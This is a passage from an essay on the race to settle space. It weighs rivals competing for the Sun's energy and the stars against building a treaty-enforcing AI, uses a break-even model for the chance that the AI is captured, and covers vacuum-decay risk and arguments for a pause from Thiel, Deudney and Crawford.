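Travelling at 91 rather than 90 per cent of the speed of light shortens the trip to Andromeda by about 30,000 years and the trip to Alpha Centauri by less than three weeks. Delaying launch to gain that speed gets a spacecraft there sooner only if the delay is shorter than the time saved. So while technology is improving quickly, A and B have little reason to rush towards distant galaxies, though they may still rush for the nearest stars.

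Sandberg thinks rational rivals might all wait until their technology can hardly improve further. But then the richer side would win everything, so the weaker side might do better to launch early and in secret.

### The race for the Sun

If resources decide who gets the stars, the most important competition may happen before anyone launches a probe. Stone divides the contest into three stages: control of the Earth through AI or self-copying machines, control of the Sun's energy through a Dyson swarm, and control of the galaxy through probes. Stone roughly estimates that the first stage decides about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the second 30 per cent, leaving almost nothing for the third.

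A swarm can grow quickly because its panels power the mines and factories that build more panels. In Stone's model, panel area grows about 80-fold in the first four years and 150-fold in five. A rival who starts four years late must therefore invest about 80 times as much to catch up. If the first mover spent $500 million, the second would need $40 billion, and might be unable to build and launch that much equipment at any price.

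At that rate, a one-month head start gives a side about 10 per cent more panels. In Sandberg's simplest case, a side with a 10 per cent lead wins every star, so B could end up with no stars if it starts its solar-panel factory a month late.

These figures come from one person's model of machines that don't exist yet. A four-year lead also seems unlikely between rivals who both understand the stakes, because neither would wait that long to start. One of them might gain such a lead by disguising the work as asteroid mining, but Stone is only about 20 per cent sure that this could succeed, and then only for a short time.

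Stone also says that a thousandth of a full swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as the Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so the multiple is nearer 20 billion. Stone's figure would be right only if the panels turned less than 4 per cent of the sunlight into power. The correction strengthens Stone's point, since even a very small part of a swarm would generate far more power than everything on Earth.

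The owner of such a swarm might be able to decide who else could leave the solar system. It could shade a rival's panels by building its own closer to the Sun, and block the laser beams that push a rival's probes. A treaty enforcer would have the same power, but no treaty would limit how the winner of a race used it.

A race could therefore end in a hegemon. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that if AI keeps growth accelerating, even a small lead could soon give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. He expects a hegemon to try to make its position permanent.

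The winner might also send out enforcers of its own. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ruling group that wanted to stop dissidents from escaping would have to reach distant galaxies before the dissidents did. It would need "police probes" across most of the universe, even if it had no other use for those regions. So even if A and B refused to build a nightwatchman together, whoever won could still build one at every star.

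If nobody wins control of the Sun, several strong powers will compete for the galaxy. Stone doubts that any of them could take all of it, but is about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition for its resources would be a moral catastrophe.

### Defence dominance cuts both ways

The violence of that competition would depend on how easily settlers could defend a star. Stone guesses that a defender needs only a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. The defender could repair damage with nearby materials, while an attacker 100 light-years away would wait a century to learn whether its strike had worked. Sandberg adds that a defender about to lose could destroy the resources the invader had come for.

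Defence this strong discourages war, but it also protects an unfair split. Suppose B has seized 90 star systems, A has 10, and an attacker must use up five systems' worth of resources to conquer one. B would lose more than it gained by attacking, and A can't correct the split, because all its resources would be enough to conquer only two systems.

On Earth, such advantages have never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody found a way to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that defenders might keep their advantage once people have invented nearly everything that can be invented. The first owners could then keep their stars indefinitely. Under a rule of finders keepers, those owners would be whoever was strongest when the launches began, and in an auction, whoever was richest.

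However, defence may be weak when settlers first arrive. Stone expects battles between spacecraft to favour the attacker, and thinks a new colony might need about 20 years to build a basic swarm. In the earlier example, A's lead over B grows by about nine years for every 1,000 light-years travelled, so it reaches 20 years only at about 2,250 light-years. At closer stars, B's probes would arrive before A's settlers had built a swarm, and the two sides could end up fighting over each one.

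### Harms that no border stops

Defence dominance does not help against a disaster that destroys attackers and defenders alike. The clearest example is vacuum decay, which would spread as a bubble at the speed of light and has no known defence. Stone also worries about self-copying machines designed to kill, and about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Defenders might be able to stop those two.

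Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would face "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting off vacuum decay, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent per century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

This calculation assumes that the systems behave independently. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or if similar AIs run them all, the risk could be far lower. Stone considers moral convergence one of the best reasons to worry less. Stone also puts the probability that the dangers are real at only 20 to 70 per cent. They may well be physically impossible, and the risk would then be zero even when multiplied by 100 billion.

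Spreading out might even offer some protection. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) considers settlements that the expansion of space eventually carries out of reach of one another's bubbles. Some people would have to leave the Local Group, which is about 5 million light-years across. Until the settlements were out of reach, each new one would still add to the danger.

Unlike vacuum decay, extreme cruelty in one colony would not physically damage its neighbours, so good lives elsewhere would remain intact. But Forethought fears that one misguided or malevolent civilisation could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and that defence dominance would prevent anyone from stopping it. The more settlements there are, the more likely this is to happen somewhere.

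A peaceful division that only assigned owners to stars wouldn't remove these dangers. A race does particular harm by leaving no time to agree on other rules. A government that stopped to negotiate a ban on dangerous experiments would fall behind one that didn't. Once the probes had left, their makers could impose a ban only by catching up with them, or by persuading colonies that might no longer care what Earth thought.

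### What a year of waiting costs

Avoiding a race takes time, and some galaxies will move out of reach in the meantime. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Beyond that, space is expanding too fast for anything we send to ever arrive. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see are still within reach.

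A signal sent a year later will fall about one light-year short, measured in today's distances. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction lost is about three times the fraction by which the radius shrinks:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a similar figure of about one part in five billion per year and considers it little reason for a desperate rush.

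| Delay before launch | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |

These figures rely on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and that if the expansion doesn't accelerate, the limits may not apply at all.

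The loss is large in absolute terms. *Forecast for the Next Eon* calculates how many human lives could have been supported by the energy that stars in our supercluster radiate uncollected into space over a century, and calls the loss "astonishing by any standard". Losing even one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year means losing roughly one large galaxy a year.

But the absolute numbers are large on both sides of the comparison. A century of preparation would put one fifty-millionth of the galaxies out of reach. If it raised the chance of a good future by one percentage point, the gain would be about 500,000 times the loss. Counting lives instead of galaxies multiplies both by the same amount. The starlight that goes uncollected during that century doesn't change the conclusion much, because a century is also about one fifty-millionth of the time the Sun has left.

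Waiting could even put more galaxies within reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light can reach 762 million bright galaxies, and those at 99 per cent can reach 4.1 billion. Settlers who spent a thousand years developing the faster probes would lose one five-millionth of the reachable universe to the delay, but could reach more than five times as many galaxies.

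A better argument for haste is that something might destroy humanity while it waits. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century. That is 5,000 times the share of the universe that becomes unreachable in the same period, and the risk from human inventions is probably much higher. But people could protect themselves against most natural disasters by settling other parts of the solar system, without sending anyone to the stars. And if the main danger is badly controlled AI, hurrying to build the machines that would launch the probes might increase it. Alien rivals would be another reason to hurry, though nobody has found any.

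For humanity as a whole, the expansion of space gives only a weak reason to rush. A government with a rival has a stronger reason. If A and B both wait a year, A loses about one five-billionth of its share, but if only A waits, it may lose its entire share. Both governments could understand this and still launch as soon as they were able, because of the same commitment problem that led them to consider an enforcer.

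## Weighing the enforcer against the race

Whoever captures the enforcer might end up with everything, and so might whoever wins the race. A and B can compare these two dangers with a simple calculation, but they would have to guess the inputs.

### The break-even point

Let a well-kept division of space be worth 1 and an empty universe be worth 0. The comparison needs four more numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
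|---|---|
| *q* | The chance that someone captures the enforcer at some point in its working life |
| *b* | The value of the future if that happens, which is below 0 if it is worse than an empty universe |
| *h* | The chance that a race produces a hegemon anyway, an outcome also worth *b* |
| *d* | The share of the value that a race wastes if it doesn't produce a hegemon |

If A and B build the enforcer, the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, is

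(1 − *q*) + *qb*

If they race, it is

*hb* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)

The enforcer is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which happens when

*q* < [1 − *hb* − (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)] / (1 − *b*)

Suppose *h* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.3. If a captured enforcer is worth nothing (*b* = 0), the race is worth 0.56, and the enforcer is better if its chance of capture is below 0.44. If a captured enforcer is as bad as a well-kept division is good (*b* = −1), the race is worth 0.36 and the threshold falls to 0.32. These numbers only illustrate the method. Nobody has good evidence for any of them.

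The same condition is easier to understand in this form:

*q* < *h* + (1 − *h*)*d* / (1 − *b*)

If the enforcer is no more likely to be captured than a race is to produce a hegemon, the enforcer is the better choice no matter how bad capture would be, because a race carries at least as much risk of the same outcome. The second term allows for a somewhat higher chance of capture because a race would also waste resources, and this allowance shrinks as capture gets worse.

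### Which guess matters most

The table changes *h* or *d* by 0.2 in each direction and leaves the other alone.

| Assumptions | Threshold for *q* if *b* = 0 | Threshold for *q* if *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| *h* = 0, *d* = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| *h* = 0.4, *d* = 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

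If capture only makes the future worthless (*b* = 0), the waste *d* matters slightly more than *h*. If capture is as bad as −1, *h* matters about twice as much as *d*, and the gap widens as *b* falls further. So people who think a captured enforcer would be terrible should care most about *h*, the chance that a race ends with a single ruler. Lowering *b* without limit reduces the threshold only from 0.44 to 0.2.

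The threshold of 0.32 also depends on treating a hegemon and a captured enforcer as equally bad. It would fall to 0.17 if a hegemon's rule were worth 0.5 and a captured enforcer −1. Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once their governments no longer need human labour for the economy or the army, so even a democratic hegemon may not deserve the higher score.

A's leaders may not accept these scores. If they expect to become the hegemon and like the idea, they will score that outcome close to 1 and see much less reason to build an enforcer. A and B are therefore most likely to agree while neither knows who would win.

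If the chance of capture is one in a thousand per century, *q* reaches 0.32 after about 39,000 years, a very short time for an institution meant to outlast the Sun. But a late capture would do less harm than an early one, because people would already have benefited from the division for a long time.

### If someone will rule anyway

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and he thinks the trend points towards a single agency at the top. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography might make it harder.

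Bostrom's prediction doesn't give a value for *h*, because it includes good singletons and ones created by agreement. But if some form of supreme power is likely, the choice is mainly about how it arises. A state that gained a decisive lead could harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He suggests a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. If *h* were 0.5, the threshold with *b* = −1 would rise above a half.

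He thinks a singleton may be needed to solve other problems besides a race for space, including arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war. But a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, and trying to create a singleton could also do damage, especially if one nation tried to force it on strong opponents. If A and B's project merely failed and they raced as they would have anyway, the break-even point would be the same. If the project started a war, they would have been better off not trying.

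### A ruler with no outside

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, said at Oxford in 2023 that perhaps we should fear a "one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*

He gives his reasons in *Part II* of an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview. He says a world state would have no check on its power and "there would be no outside left". He expects very high taxes in a world where nobody could move away, which he compares to "East Germany with no escape". Such a state would have to monitor every keystroke to stop people from developing dangerous AI.

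Thiel also has a theory of how a world government could come to power. He interprets the Antichrist of Christian prophecy as a ruler who would win people over by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering safety. He rejects the slogan "one world or none", from a 1946 film, because it makes a world state look like the only way to survive. He wants some globalisation but no government above the nations.

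A treaty-enforcing AI resembles the world government that Peter Thiel fears. People would build it to prevent a catastrophe, it would monitor their industry, and nobody could escape it. In an earlier essay, which Forethought quotes, Thiel praised outer space for its "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Putting an enforcing AI on every space probe would end that possibility.

But Thiel says people should worry more about the world state because almost nobody does. That is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show that a world state is more likely or worse than the alternatives. Even if *b* is as low as he fears, the threshold doesn't fall below *h*. To reject every enforcer on these grounds, he would also need to show that many independent powers would survive a race.

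Thiel's argument has since become more political. Reason (2025) reports that he named Bostrom in a lecture as one of the people who "argue for world government to stop science". That is a poor description of the singleton paper, which lists advantages and disadvantages and doesn't propose stopping science. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes worldwide treaties, harmonised regulations and AI moratoriums as the structures a future world ruler would need, on Thiel's theory. Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The essay that prompted the article, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, is mostly about theology. Thiel's business interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't show how likely anyone is to capture an enforcer.

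*A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue between two members of a discussion group, raises a less dramatic version of the worry. One of them argues that large organisations tend to become dysfunctional and that only competition keeps them working. This person would accept a coordinating body above many small states that compete fiercely, preferably in trade, culture and sport. A commenter replies that internal politics, not foreign rivals, keeps the American government stable. An enforcer with a short code could leave A and B free to compete in everything except seizing stars, but the enforcer itself would have no competitor.

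### Catastrophe and freedom

Forethought worries less about wasted fuel than about the disasters that unsupervised colonies might cause, which could make *d* large even if no fuel were wasted. Suppose Binder's 25 per cent estimate for vacuum decay is right, and that if colonists can trigger it, somebody in an ungoverned universe eventually will. A race without a hegemon would then lose at least a quarter of the value on average. This result is close to the 0.3 in the example, but it assumes that nightwatchmen would prevent the disaster and that different civilisations wouldn't all independently decide against triggering it.

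Forethought regards the nightwatchman as close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. But Forethought demands strong guarantees, a much stricter standard than the break-even test, under which a 30 per cent chance of capture would be acceptable in the example with *b* = −1.

Stone fears that an enforcer would restrict free will, which includes people's ability to reflect on their values and set their own goals. If losing some of this freedom lowered the value of a perfectly enforced division to 0.8, the threshold with *b* = −1 would fall from 0.32 to 0.24. If it lowered the value below 0.36, the race would be better even if nobody could ever capture the enforcer.

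Stone looks for other ways to make the universe safe. The danger comes from many powerful civilisations making independent choices, so removing any one of those features would reduce it. Identical AIs could run every star system in the same way. Robots could gather energy from distant, uninhabited stars, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Each option restricts people, and Stone declines to choose among them.

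### Staying home or taking a government along

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that people should not settle space for now. In Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, he defines "space expansionism" as the belief that humans can and should go into space and will benefit greatly from it. He mainly objects to colonies, large-scale mining and weapons, and he supports some uses of space, including satellites that check compliance with arms treaties.

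Crawford (2022) explains in *Brightening the Skies* that Deudney's reasons are political. Colonies might fight one another or the Earth, and anyone who could change an asteroid's orbit could use the asteroid as a weapon of mass destruction. Settlement could also make governments more tyrannical. A world government would have no outsiders to arm against until independent colonies existed, and fear of those colonies might then push even a free republic towards repression.

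This argument can be used for or against an enforcer. If an enforcer reliably prevented attacks between worlds, their governments would have less excuse for repression. But it would have to concentrate force to do this, which is what Deudney wants to avoid. He doubts that people can build institutions good enough to restrain such power in space.

Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees that an ungoverned expansion would be dangerous, but thinks a federation could govern it. Every colony would belong to the federation from the start and run its own affairs. The federal government would only handle common problems and guarantee basic rights. His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50. He also points out that even if nobody ever left Earth, a world government would need considerable power to deal with problems here.

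The solar system wouldn't be too large for a federation. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787, when Americans wrote their constitution, a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. But this doesn't extend to other stars, because a message takes four years to reach even Alpha Centauri. A federation that wanted to protect rights there would need something like a nightwatchman.

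The federation would also need the power to overrule its members. The American federation fought a civil war when the southern states tried to leave. Crawford argues that without the union there would probably have been many more wars between the states. That may be true, but A would be joining a federation that might one day send an army against it. A would at least get a vote on how to use that army, which it would not get under an AI with a fixed code.

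Timing is a bigger problem for A and B. Crawford accepts that humanity lacks the sense of common identity that a world federation would need. He hopes that seeing the Earth from space will help create that identity, and expects world and interplanetary institutions to develop over roughly the rest of this century. If two distrustful powers can launch within a few years, they can't wait that long unless they first agree not to launch.

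### Postponing every launch

Deudney wants to postpone settlement for "at least the next several centuries", though he accepts that humanity must leave the Earth eventually. *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), by a philosopher who posts online as Caleb, argues instead that nobody should begin an effectively irreversible expansion, such as launching self-copying probes, until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering.

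A pause keeps more options open than either an enforcer or a race, because nobody has yet left for the stars and no machine has permanent authority over them. Even after a century's delay, almost all of the universe that is reachable now would still be reachable. But somebody has to stop those who refuse to wait.

One of the speakers in *A Brief Chat on World Government* proposes forbidding colonies on other planets until there is a good world government, then realises that enforcing the ban would take a world government. The review *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* criticises Deudney for saying too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays may require more agreement between countries than is feasible, and finds it more promising to decide in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes.

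The force needed to maintain a pause depends on how many people could break it. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for their fusion-powered launch imply that each intergalactic probe needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or roughly a year and a half of humanity's present energy use. Nobody could secretly gather that much today, but someone who owned a billionth of the Sun's output could gather it in 40 minutes. Slower probes to nearby stars would need far less energy, so the main obstacle to launching them today is that nobody can build a machine that copies itself at its destination.

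As long as only A and B can build such machines, they might enforce a pause themselves. If inspections gave A enough warning to launch at the same time as B, cheating would give B a payoff of 2 in the original table instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by waiting. They would not need an AI that could defeat them both. But each would have to keep probes almost ready to launch, and a false alarm could start the race.

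Once thousands of companies could launch, A and B would again need a central enforcer, able to inspect and stop every one of them. Its job would be simpler, because it wouldn't have to decide who owned which star or control colonies it couldn't see. A and B could also agree to end the ban without recalling anyone. But the enforcer's power within the solar system would be almost as great, and just as useful to anyone who captured it.

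The longer the pause, the more likely someone is to break it.

| Chance each year that someone breaks the pause | Chance it lasts 30 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A pause of a few centuries, as Deudney proposes, would therefore need very reliable enforcement, but a few decades might be long enough to make an enforcer much safer. Suppose that with *b* = −1, an enforcer built now has a 0.4 chance of capture, so it is worth 0.2, less than the race at 0.36. If research during a pause reduced that chance to 0.1, the enforcer would be worth 0.8. Even a pause that might fail would then be better than racing immediately, provided its failure only led to the same race.

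But if the pause failed, the race that followed might be worse, because a cheat who launched by surprise could take everything. If that raised *h* to 0.6, the race would be worth −0.32, and the pause would need at least a 61 per cent chance of lasting until the safer enforcer was ready. With a 1 per cent risk of failure each year, the researchers would have about 50 years to finish it.

A ban that covered only interstellar launches would also leave A and B free to compete for the Sun's energy. If A built solar collectors faster than B throughout the pause, it could become the hegemon without launching a probe. The two powers would have to share or limit solar energy as well, so inspectors would have more to monitor and both governments would have more reasons to refuse the treaty.

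Thiel fears that a society without growth would turn into a nasty struggle over fixed resources and become more totalitarian. A pause would not have to stop growth, because people could still use the Sun's energy. But strict limits on its use would strengthen his objection.

Stone thinks staying in the solar system forever would be too great a sacrifice to be a serious option, and that the existence of aliens would strengthen the case for expanding quickly. So A and B would need a way to end the pause. If they set a date, each would prepare to race when it arrived. If they waited for proof that an enforcer was safe, whoever judged the proof could extend the pause indefinitely by never accepting it.
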